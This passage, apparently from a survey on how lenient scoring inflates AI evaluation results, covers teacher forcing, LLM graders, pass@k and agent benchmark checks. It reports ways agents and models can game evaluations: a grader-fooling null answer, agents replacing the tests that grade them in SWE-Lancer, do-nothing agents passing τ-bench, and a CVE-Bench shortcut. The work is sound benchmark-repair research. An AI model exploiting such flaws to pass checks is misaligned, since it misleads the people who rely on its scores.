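Rewarding only the format of answers raised the score by 16.4 points, even though it teaches no mathematics. The untrained model's scores in the two evaluations differ by about 15 points. A scoring rule that rejected 24% of the untrained model's correct answers would explain this difference, and training that only taught the model to format its answers correctly could then remove most of it.

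The right-hand column is only a rough guide, because it combines scores from two evaluation set-ups. If the better set-up had also raised the trained models' scores by 15 points, the reported gains would all stand. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures rather than rerunning the models, because the trained versions had not been released. Their analysis therefore shows that the papers gave too little evidence for their claims, not that training did nothing. They asked researchers to release the trained models and each individual output with future papers, so that others could rescore them.

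Chandak and colleagues suggest several ways to raise a model's score without training, including a better prompt, better code for extracting answers, a larger output limit and a few worked examples. If these raise the score as much as reinforcement learning does, the gain from reinforcement learning is not evidence of better reasoning.

Format may not be the whole explanation. *Spurious Rewards* reported that rewards that worked on Qwen often failed on other model families, such as Llama 3. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined several of these surprising results and linked the conflicting conclusions to how well a model already suits the task.

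### Teacher forcing at test time

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the ones before it. Teacher forcing replaces the model's own earlier choices with the correct ones. This is a normal way to train a model because it speeds up learning and stops one early mistake from spoiling the rest of a sentence, but using it in a test gives the model most of the answer.

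Suppose the reference is "New York City" and the model, left alone, would write "Los Angeles". If each word is one token, a test with teacher forcing runs like this:

| Step | Text the model receives | Its next word | Correct word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The head office is in | Los | New |
| 2 | The head office is in New | York | York |
| 3 | The head office is in New York | City | City |

The model gets two of three words right and scores 0.67, although it would have named the wrong city. The test also reveals the answer's length, because the model makes exactly as many predictions as the reference has words, so it can't lose credit for stopping too early or writing too much.

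Teacher forcing has a proper use in evaluation. Tran uses it to measure the probability a model assigns to a given answer, which requires feeding that answer in. The result is misleading when researchers present it as text that the model can produce.

#### Turning brain signals into text

Several research groups have tried to generate sentences from electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. A working system could help people who have lost the ability to speak. The groups usually use ZuCo, a set of recordings of volunteers reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. An encoder network converts the signals into input for a pretrained language model, which writes the sentence.

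Some researchers used teacher forcing openly. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of one system, DeWave, said they used it to prevent errors from accumulating. As with point adjustment, the reason is understandable, since one wrong word can lead to more errors in the rest of the sentence. But teacher forcing requires the correct transcript, which doesn't exist when someone who cannot speak uses the system.

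In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), Jo, Yang and colleagues tested three language models with and without teacher forcing. They also replaced the brain signals with random numbers, in both training and testing. They split the data by sentence, so no test sentence appeared in training. The table shows BLEU-1, which is roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the reference.

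| Language model | Brain signals, teacher forcing | Noise, teacher forcing | Brain signals, unaided | Noise, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 39.3 | 39.7 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Pegasus | 38.2 | 39.2 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| T5 | 43.5 | 43.6 | 16.6 | 15.5 |

Teacher forcing multiplied scores by about three or more, and with it every model scored as well on noise as on brain signals. Jo and colleagues also trained BART on brain signals and tested it on noise, then did the reverse. With teacher forcing, these versions scored 39.3 and 39.7. The language models were evidently predicting each word from the correct words before it and making little or no use of the recordings.

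For a review that called a film neither particularly good nor monstrous, the version trained on brain signals and the version trained on noise produced the same string of words with teacher forcing, and several of those words matched the review. Without teacher forcing, the brain-signal version produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946," and the noise version produced text about someone's degree from the University of Virginia.

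Removing teacher forcing therefore lowered the scores but did not make them meaningful. Without it, noise input also produces a BLEU-1 of 14, because an unrelated English sentence shares common words with almost any reference. If noise had not been tested, that score could be mistaken for weak decoding. T5 is a possible exception, since it scored about one point higher with brain signals than with noise. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap for T5 in 2026, but after testing eight models on ZuCo they concluded that scores from real signals were not statistically distinguishable from scores from noise.

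They blame the data as well as the scoring, because a person's EEG changes from hour to hour and ZuCo has no repeated readings of the same sentence on different days. For their new data set, COFETT, volunteers silently recalled the same sentences 4 or 16 times over several days. Instead of writing text, each system converts the signal into a numerical representation of meaning, which is scored by its correlation with the representation of the correct sentence. The eight models scored between 0.09 and 0.17 with brain signals and between 0.01 and 0.07 with noise.

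This is some evidence that EEG carries information about language, but there are reasons for caution. For all eight models, the paper lists the same noise score on COFETT as on ZuCo, to two decimal places of a percent. Separate tests would be very unlikely to agree so closely because the two data sets contain different sentences, so the noise scores for COFETT may not come from COFETT. The training and test recordings also come from different sessions in which the same person repeated the same sentences. A system may have learned to recognize familiar sentences, which is easier than decoding new ones.

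#### Editing facts in language models

Model editing changes a specific fact in a trained language model, such as the name of a company's head, without retraining the whole model. The standard test is to ask the model about the fact and check for the new answer. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes doing this with teacher forcing, in which the evaluator joins the question and the correct answer into one text and runs the model over it once to get a prediction for every token of the answer. This is quicker than having the model write the answer token by token, which may have helped the practice spread.

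In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of teacher forcing by scoring the same edited models with and without it. They did this for two ways of phrasing the input and kept everything else the same. Every editing method did worse when the model had to write the answer unaided, and the weakest methods lost the most, so teacher forcing had made the gap between poor and good methods look smaller than it was.

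A small error rate per token can cause a large drop in score when a model has to generate the whole answer unaided. If a model predicts each token correctly 90% of the time when given the correct text so far, teacher forcing gives a score of 0.90. Unaided, it has to get every token right in a row, which for a five-token answer happens 0.9^5, or 59%, of the time if errors are independent. At 60% per token, the score falls from 0.60 to 0.08. Real errors are not independent, but scores will generally fall more for longer answers and weaker methods.

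Some later work has changed its practice. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), which studies long series of edits, uses unaided writing as a core measure and cites Yang and colleagues as the reason. It also notes that existing methods often do well under teacher forcing but do much worse without it after aggressive changes to the model's weights.

### Language models as graders

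None of these string rules matches "the FBI" to "Federal Bureau of Investigation" unless someone has listed both names. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) use this example in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* to explain why they score forecasts with a model grader, which decides whether an answer agrees with the reference. The grader can also detect when an answer names the reference only to reject it, which a containment rule can't do.

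Some graders have no reference answer. AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models, has a grader compare two answers to the same instruction, one from the system under test and one from a standard model. The score is the share of comparisons that the tested system wins. *Line Goes Up?* (2025), a critique of language model benchmarks, cites 2024 work by Zheng and colleagues, who found that a "null model", which returns the same text whatever the instruction, could achieve a high win rate. They had designed that text to mislead the grader, so an ordinary constant answer would probably not have done as well. Their result is better evidence of how much deliberate cheating can raise a score than of how much honest scores are inflated.

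Giving a grader a reference answer does not always prevent it from accepting wrong answers. In 2025 Zhao and colleagues reported that graders sometimes marked nearly empty answers as correct, including a lone punctuation mark or an opening phrase with no solution after it. They then trained a grader on examples of empty openings labeled as wrong. This should make it reject similar openings, though not necessarily fluent wrong answers.

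Another proposed repair is to have the grader commit to its own answer before judging someone else's. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports that a grader that gets the question wrong tends to accept answers that make the same mistake. The paper's author is founding a company that assesses automated graders and so has an interest in showing that they fail, but tested public software so that others could reproduce the findings. The paper also cites two studies from July 2026 that report lenient errors in graders without a reference. In one, by Zhou, models trained against such a grader became more convincing but not more correct.

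Newer graders can agree closely with people on some tasks. In *MEMLENS*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models remember images from long conversations and used a large open model to score the answers. A second grader from another company scored the same answers, and the two graders had a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Because two graders can make the same mistakes, Ren and colleagues also compared the first grader with the consensus of three people.

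In another test, which works as a no-skill baseline, they removed the images from 634 questions that depended on them, and the accuracy of two leading models fell from about 90% to below 2%. If the same grader scored this test, it accepted at most 2% of the wrong answers the models gave without the images.

Other graders do less well. Kate and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to judge values taken from software replies, and it was often the most lenient of their three rules. They say it had a high false positive rate, meaning it accepted many wrong answers. Tran set a minimum accuracy for a model grader before running the main experiment, but the grader missed it, so containment remained the main rule.

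Two people labeled 300 answers for Tran without knowing which condition each came from, and they agreed on 253 (93%) of the 272 that both considered clear. A grader that matches one person's labels 93% of the time may therefore be about as reliable as a second person.

The choice between containment and a model grader nearly reversed one of Tran's conclusions. Tran had decided in advance that if a model corrected at least 15% of its persistent errors without being told the answer, the claim that such errors are hard to fix would fail for that model. Under containment, Llama-3-8B corrected 15 of 160, or 9%. With labels from language models that read the answers, it corrected 24 of 160, exactly 15%. But according to the new labels, nine of those 24 had been right from the start and were in the sample only because containment had wrongly rejected the earlier answers. When Tran used the new labels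 both to choose the questions and to score the answers, the figure was 15 of 149, or 10%.

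## Counting the best of many attempts, 2019–2026

A scoring rule can also be lenient about the number of tries. Many tests of language models let a model attempt each problem several times and count the problem as solved if any attempt is right. This score is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. It has legitimate uses, but it can give a high score to a model that fails on most attempts.

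### From a search budget to pass@k

The idea of counting the best of many attempts came from code generation. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) described a system that translates pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary language, into C++. A translation model suggested up to 100 versions of each line, and a search tried combinations until a program compiled and passed public tests. The system could submit only that one program, which also had to pass hidden tests. The paper reported the "success rate at B", the share of problems solved within B trials. With 100 trials it was 44.7%, compared with 25.6% when the system used the model's first choice for every line.

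The search did not use the hidden tests, so a programmer who can write a few tests could use the system in the same way and expect a similar benefit. Kulal and colleagues also calculated that, given the candidate lines, a search with unlimited trials could succeed 55.2% of the time on one test set and 71.4% on another. They labeled this separately as an oracle rate.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They ran the programs instead of comparing their text with a reference, since two correct programs can look very different. They took pass@k from Kulal and colleagues but described it more simply. A problem counts as solved if any of k programs passes the tests, with no second set of tests for the program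 that the search selects. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100.

Chen and colleagues argued that repeated attempts approximate real programming, where programmers try something, see it fail and fix it. The comparison is reasonable as long as the programmer has tests as good as the benchmark's.

### The estimator

To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues draw n attempts per problem, where n is larger than k, and count the c correct ones. They then calculate how often a random group of k from those n would contain at least one correct attempt. Measuring pass@5 by drawing only five attempts and checking whether any is correct wastes information, because a problem with one correct attempt counts the same as a problem with five. The result also varies a lot from run to run.

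There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts from n. A group contains no correct attempt only if all k come from the n − c wrong ones, which can happen in C(n − c, k) ways. The estimate is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and two are right. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them include only wrong attempts, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Pass@1 is 0.20. The benchmark's pass@5 or pass@1 score is the average of that value over all problems.

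A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives 0.67 here when p is the observed success rate. The formula is exact if p is the model's true success rate, but it is too low on average when p is estimated from a few attempts. If the true rate is 0.20, pass@5 is 0.67. Over many sets of ten attempts, the formula would average 0.59 and the estimator 0.67. The estimator is unbiased because any k of the n attempts are as good a sample as k fresh ones.

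Pass@k also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's outputs are. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The higher temperature helps pass@100 because only the best attempt counts, and more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. If a paper reports each score at its own best temperature, the model may not reach both scores at any single setting.

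### Oracle selection and its alternatives

Chen and colleagues pointed out that pass@k amounts to having an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best attempt. Someone using Codex to complete a line of code has no such oracle and wants to see one suggestion. Chen and colleagues measured the difference using a version called Codex-S, which solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 44.5% when scored on the attempt to which it had assigned the highest average probability, and 77.5% when the oracle picked. Selecting by probability therefore produced about a sixth of the gain that the oracle did.

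Oracle selection is fair when the user has a reliable checker. A mathematician who wants a formal proof can run a proof checker on every attempt and keep the one that passes, so pass@100 describes what they would get from 100 attempts. It is also fair for testing whether a system could ever produce a certain output, which is why evaluators use repeated attempts in tests of dangerous capabilities.

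Counting the best of several attempts is harder to justify when users cannot recognize a right answer. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six language models translate 15 software requirements into logical formulas, five times each, and reported pass@1, pass@3 and pass@5. They judged the 450 formulas by hand. They write that people without training in formal methods find it difficult to tell whether a formula matches the requirement. Such a person would have five formulas and no dependable way to choose among them, so pass@1 is the relevant figure. Newcomb and Ochoa tried to help these users by having the models explain each formula in plain language.

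An evaluation can use repeated attempts without an oracle in several ways. A majority vote takes the most common answer, which works if wrong answers are scattered but fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. A learned selector is a second model that scores the attempts and picks one, so its own errors limit the result. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts are right, which suits a system that has to do the same job correctly every day. If c of n sampled attempts are right, it can be estimated as C(c, k) / C(n, k).

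Two models with the same pass@1 can score very differently on these measures. Suppose model A has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, while model B always answers the same half of the questions correctly and gets the rest wrong.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| pass@8 | 0.996 | 0.50 |
| pass^8 | 0.004 | 0.50 |
| Majority vote of 8, wrong answers all different | 0.97 | 0.50 |
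| Majority vote of 8, wrong answers all the same | 0.50 | 0.50 |

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a measure that shows such differences. Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. A low τ shows how many problems the model can sometimes solve, and a high τ shows how many it solves dependably. Given enough attempts, Model A has a Cover@τ of about 1 at τ = 0.3 and about 0 at τ = 0.9. Model B scores 0.50 at both values.

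*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with reinforcement learning, recommends pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability, and warns against switching between them without saying so. Some papers report both. *AnalogMaster* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system for designing analog circuits succeeded 92.9% of the time at pass@1 (about one failure in 14) and 99.9% at pass@5 (one in 1,000).

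### What guessing earns

If a guess is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent guesses is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Type of question | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.12 | 0.64 |

Eight random guesses per question would earn 0.90 on a four-option test. This is why *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on a method for training reasoning models, leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results. The second row matters for the AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test models. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing is nearly useless with one attempt but not with a thousand. A model's wrong answers are not uniformly random, so its chance of guessing correctly may be higher or lower. Small round numbers are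 probably more common both as guesses and as answers.

Guessing is almost worthless under pass^k. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a random guesser has about one chance in 10 million of answering a five-option question correctly ten times out of ten. But pass^k can also be harsh on a good model. A model that is right 90% of the time on each question has a pass^10 of only 0.35.

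#### The closest of several predicted paths

Researchers who forecast where pedestrians and vehicles will go use a similar rule. A model predicts K possible paths, and its score is the error of the path closest to the real one. The motive is sensible, since someone at a corner might go left or right, and a model that predicts both should not lose credit for the one that did not happen.

Scoring only the best of 20 predictions can greatly reduce the measured error, even when the predictions use no information about which way a person will turn. Suppose pedestrians walk 6 meters in a straight line, and every direction within 45 degrees of straight ahead is equally likely. Predicting that everyone walks straight ahead gives an average error of 2.3 meters at the end of the path. A baseline that spreads 20 straight paths evenly across the same range has an average best-of-20 error of only 0.12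 meters, about 95% lower.

To avoid all 20 paths, a robot would have to stay out of the whole quarter circle, and if it picked one path at random, it would usually pick a bad one. The rule is more informative if the model must also assign each path a probability, because widely spread paths with equal probabilities then earn little credit for the one that happened to be right.

### When the checker makes mistakes

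The lucky attempts discussed so far were at least correct answers. If the checker is imperfect, more attempts also mean more chances for a wrong answer to pass. If it passes a wrong answer 5% of the time, the probability that at least one of 20 wrong attempts passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 0.64. GenProg's search for patches had the same weakness.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, examined how this affects a popular proposal to match a stronger model by having a cheap, weak one try repeatedly until its program passes the tests. They drew at least 200 programs per problem from most models, checked them with HumanEval's original tests, and then retested the passing programs on HumanEval+, a much more thorough set of tests for the same problems.

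Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the thorough ones. In one problem, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One faulty program converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

These errors put a ceiling on what resampling can achieve, however many attempts one can afford. With t as the true success rate and l as the lenient error rate, as before, the first answer to pass is right with probability

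t / (t + (1 − t)l)

This assumes that the checker never rejects a right answer. With l = 0.05, a model with t = 0.30 can reach 0.90, but one with t = 0.05 can reach only 0.51. A model that is right 60% of the time on its first attempt will beat the model with t = 0.05, even if the latter has unlimited attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found this on HumanEval+, where several models' ceilings were below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

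Pass@k would hide the problem if the same tests both selected and scored the programs. In the example with t = 0.05, the score would climb toward 1.00 while only 51% of the accepted programs were right. In 2019, Kulal and colleagues used a final check on hidden tests, which guards against this as long as the hidden tests are more thorough than the public ones.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They gave a correct program a value of 1, subtracted various penalties for a wrong one that passed, and ignored computing time. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero. More attempts become harmful because a model solves the easy problems in its first few tries, and a program that passes on the harder problems that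 remain is more likely to be wrong.

The best number of attempts varied between models. With more attempts, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama models. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They studied only short Python problems, with tests written by people. Tests written by a language model might accept more wrong programs and would also reject some correct ones.

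### The best of many prompts

Researchers can also use repeated attempts to raise a score by choosing the best complete run, such as the prompt that scores highest on a whole test. This helps a guesser much less than choosing the best attempt on each question. If ten guessers answered 100 yes-or-no questions at random, and each question counted as correct when any of them got it right, they would average 0.999. The best single guesser of the ten would average only 0.575, the figure from Yauney and Mimno cited earlier.

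Their maximum random baseline is easy to derive. Let F(j) be the probability that one guesser gets at most j of n questions right, which the binomial distribution gives. The best of t guessers gets at most j right only if all t of them do, which has probability F(j)^t. The probability that the best one gets exactly j right is therefore F(j)^t − F(j − 1)^t, and the expected best accuracy is

(1/n) × Σ j × [F(j)^t − F(j − 1)^t], summed over j from 1 to n

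The baseline rises quickly with t on a small test but very slowly on a large one. Ten guessers can reach 0.575 on a test with 100 questions, but it would take more than 10,000 to reach that score with 1,000 questions.

Yauney and Mimno applied this to results two other groups published in 2024. Mizrahi and colleagues had tested differently worded instructions on two collections of tasks, and Sclar and colleagues had tested different prompt layouts.

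| Published results | Prompts tried | Above ordinary chance | Also above the maximum random baseline | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mizrahi, BIG-bench Hard | 10 | 152 | 147 | 3.3% |
| Mizrahi, BIG-bench Lite | 10 | 116 | 109 | 6.0% |
| Sclar | 320 | 51 | 46 | 9.8% |

Most of the published results still beat the stricter baseline. The share that no longer did was smaller than the 22% in Yauney and Mimno's own experiment, which they had deliberately made difficult by using small, compressed models and no more than 200 questions per task. The stricter baseline matters most when scores are close to chance, and hardly at all when a model is clearly good at the task.

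The maximum random baseline, the score expected from the best of many random guessers, can also help researchers avoid using a test set unnecessarily. Yauney and Mimno chose the best of 200 prompts on one part of each data set and checked whether it beat chance on the rest. A prompt that had beaten the maximum random baseline on the first part was more likely to do so than one that had beaten only ordinary chance. To calculate the baseline, readers need to know how many prompts the researchers tried, but few papers include that number. In a random sample of 20 conference papers from 2023, six used several prompts, three of those reported the best score, and only one of the three included the number of prompts tried.

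### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

The biggest dispute over pass@k concerns how today's reasoning models learn. Developers train a base model by reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding it when its final answer matches a reference or its code passes tests. Pass@1 usually rises a lot, either because the model has learned to solve new problems or because it has learned to solve more reliably the problems it could already solve occasionally.

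Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to settle this by comparing models before and after RL at large k. If RL teaches new skills, the trained model should still solve more problems than the base model when both get hundreds of attempts. On tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128.

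The curves can cross, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and after RL it has a 60% chance on 50 of them and no chance on the rest. Pass@1 rises from 0.02 to 0.30, but pass@256 falls from 0.99 to 0.50. Yue and colleagues saw a milder version of this during one training run: pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They concluded that RL makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's written solutions raised its curve at every k.

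#### Lucky answers

This argument holds only if the base model's rare successes are real solutions. To guard against lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from the visual tests and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had at least one for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. These results are good evidence that the base model was not just guessing, but the AIME sample is tiny.

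Yue and colleagues also argued that a model cannot pass a full set of unit tests by guessing, so lucky guesses should not affect the programming results. Stroebl and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because they found that weak models do pass incomplete tests with faulty programs. Yue and colleagues reduced this risk by using the extended tests of HumanEval+ for part of their comparison.

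In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied that pass@k itself was at fault, because it gives full credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same formula, but c counts only attempts in which both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the working a model writes before its answer, are right. In the earlier example, with two right answers out of ten, pass@5 was 0.78. If the working was right in only one of those two, CoT-Pass@5 would be 0.50.

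They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RL. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because the base model's training data predate that competition. RL made less difference on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model solved the problems with correct reasoning within a few attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement.

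Reading so much mathematics by hand was impractical, so Wen and colleagues used a small language model to judge the working. With 1,024 attempts, a judge that occasionally accepts bad reasoning will probably accept some of it on most problems. Such errors would tend to help the base model, which had more flawed solutions, so they would not explain the trained model's lead. Errors in the other direction might explain or exaggerate that lead, if the judge rejected sound working more often when it came from the base model, perhaps because it was untidy or skipped steps. Wen and colleagues had the judge check each solution several times, and the trained model still led when they required every check to agree. They also read some of the hardest cases themselves. Even so, the main result rests on one pair of models.

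#### Finishing on time and solving new problems

Later work has examined where the gains come from. One source is that trained models more often finish within the evaluator's limit on output length, and an unfinished answer scores zero. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 RL models with the models they started from, using eight attempts per problem. The paper split each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts despite finishing each one.

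Under tight limits, finishing more answers accounted for 82% of the change, and the starting models closed most of that gap when the limits were loosened. When the limits were loose enough, most of the gain came from answering correctly more often. Newly solved problems, minus those the trained model could no longer solve, added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

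Yang also rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up. Many such successes are bound to be chance, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row. Two features of the study make new abilities harder to find. All 20 models started from ones that already produced long chains of reasoning, and nearly all had trained mainly on mathematics, so there was little reason to expect new abilities in physics. The main physics set also left out problems that the starting model for Yang's own training experiment never solved, although Yang checked the result on 671 problems without this filter.

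In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of RL's benefit a small base model could get by borrowing some tokens from the RL-trained model. RL had raised pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write its own solutions, but used the trained model's preferred next token wherever the two models disagreed. These replacements affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%.

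The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. RL had therefore removed some useful variety from the model, and this loss was not necessary for higher accuracy. The mixture is more a diagnostic tool than a practical method because it has to run both models at every step.

Factual recall shows a similar pattern. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that RL-trained models had a large lead on trivia questions at up to 64 attempts, but the lead shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. RL seems to have made facts the models already held easier to retrieve.

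But the curves do not always cross. The model trained with *INFUSER* stayed ahead of its base model up to 128 attempts on four sets of mathematics problems, though on BBEH, a test of general reasoning, the base model caught up at four. The clearest exception is *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a model to write formal specifications, precise statements of what a program should do. After 256 attempts, the RL model had solved 96.3% of the problems and its starting model 85.7%. The RL model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. With eight attempts, the RL model already scored higher than the starting model did with 256.

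A plausible explanation is that RL adds more where the starting model is weak. The training data for base models often includes problems similar to those on popular mathematics tests, and the models can already solve most of the test problems occasionally, so RL adds little except reliability. Formal specifications are probably much rarer in training data.

The dispute is also partly about what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain a correct solution. Any boundary measured with pass@k therefore depends on the k at which researchers stop. In *AuXSpec*, the starting model trailed the RL model by 13.0 points at 128 attempts and by 10.6 at 256, and a thousand attempts might have narrowed the gap further. Someone who needs a specification today would still be much better off with the RL model.

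## Checking whether an agent finished its task, 2023–2026

Repeated attempts are only as useful as the check that separates the good ones from the bad, and that check is hard to write for AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The result may be a changed booking, an edited program or a long reply that contains the answer, and two agents can complete the same task in different ways. Benchmark developers mostly use four kinds of check, and an agent can pass any of them without finishing the task.

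For tasks that involve changing something, the customer-service benchmark τ-bench compares the final state of a database with the state it should be in. An agent that did nothing could therefore pass airline tasks where the right response was to refuse, since a correct refusal also leaves the database unchanged.

If the agent's task is to find information, a string check looks for the reference answer in its reply. This is containment match again, so an agent can pass by copying out every record it can access, including the right one.

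For programming tasks, the benchmark runs hidden tests on the finished code. The code may pass but still fail on inputs the tests don't cover.

When a fixed check won't work, a language model grades the result. WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, includes unanswerable questions whose reference answer is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that its grader accepted an empty reply to these questions, so an agent could pass them without looking anything up.

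### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on problems like these. They drew on earlier reports of faults, their own experience building benchmarks, and 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that had won academic awards.

The checklist has three parts. Task validity means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark's developers want to measure. Outcome validity means the check passes if and only if the agent completed the task. The third part covers reporting, including whether the developers publish their code, admit known weaknesses and compare their results with suitable baselines.

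Most items on the checklist apply to one kind of check. Developers who use string checks should account for words like "not" and prevent agents from passing by listing every possible answer. Those who compare databases should include records that should not change, to catch an agent that books the right flight but also cancels someone else's. Hidden tests need an objective measure of quality, such as how much of the code they run, and a model grader needs evidence that it agrees with people. The checklist also recommends writing a scripted solver for each task to prove that the task is possible.

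Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. All ten fell short on reporting, and eight were published without mention of weaknesses in their design. The table lists the errors that Zhu and colleagues measured themselves.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as a correct refusal | 38 points too high |
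| τ-bench, airline tasks | The agent can also list every possible answer | 40 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | Agents could replace the tests that graded them | up to 100 points too high |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose string checks and an unvalidated model grader | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
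| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after release and broke the checks | 28 points too low |

These figures measure different things. The KernelBench error comes from programs that an earlier project had published as correct, so it shows how far real results were inflated. The SWE-Lancer figure is what a cheating agent could score, and it doesn't show that any published agent got its score that way. The τ-bench figures also come from contrived agents. A competent agent earns the same passes legitimately when it reads the policy and refuses, so its score may be inflated by much less than 38 points.

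The OSWorld figure is probably an upper limit. Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks (28%), so repairing them would raise an agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 points only if the agent then completed all 13.

The same paper details the repair of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. For one type of attack, the check searched a log for a telltale command without confirming that the database had executed it, which inflated performance by 32.5%. For another type, agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the researchers suspected a bug and found that agents could reach the target server by a shortcut. Removing the shortcut lowered success rates by 10%. A no-skill baseline might not have exposed either flaw, because an agent had to do something to trigger them. Simpler flaws were still turning up in 2026, as in *Avalon-M1*'s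 programming tasks, where constant outputs earned high scores.

### SWE-bench and the patches that pass but are wrong

SWE-bench became the standard test for programming agents after its release in 2023. Each problem starts from an issue, a bug report or request filed with one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the developers resolved the issue. Its patch must pass two sets of hidden tests. The first set failed before the developers' own fix and passed afterwards. The second set passed both before and after the fix, and checks that the patch hasn't broken existing behavior.

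GenProg had used nearly the same rule in 2009, except that it could run the tests while it searched. An agent that cannot see the tests is less likely to find a patch that passes them without fixing the bug. But these projects' developers wrote their tests to confirm one particular fix, and a wrong patch can pass them by accident.

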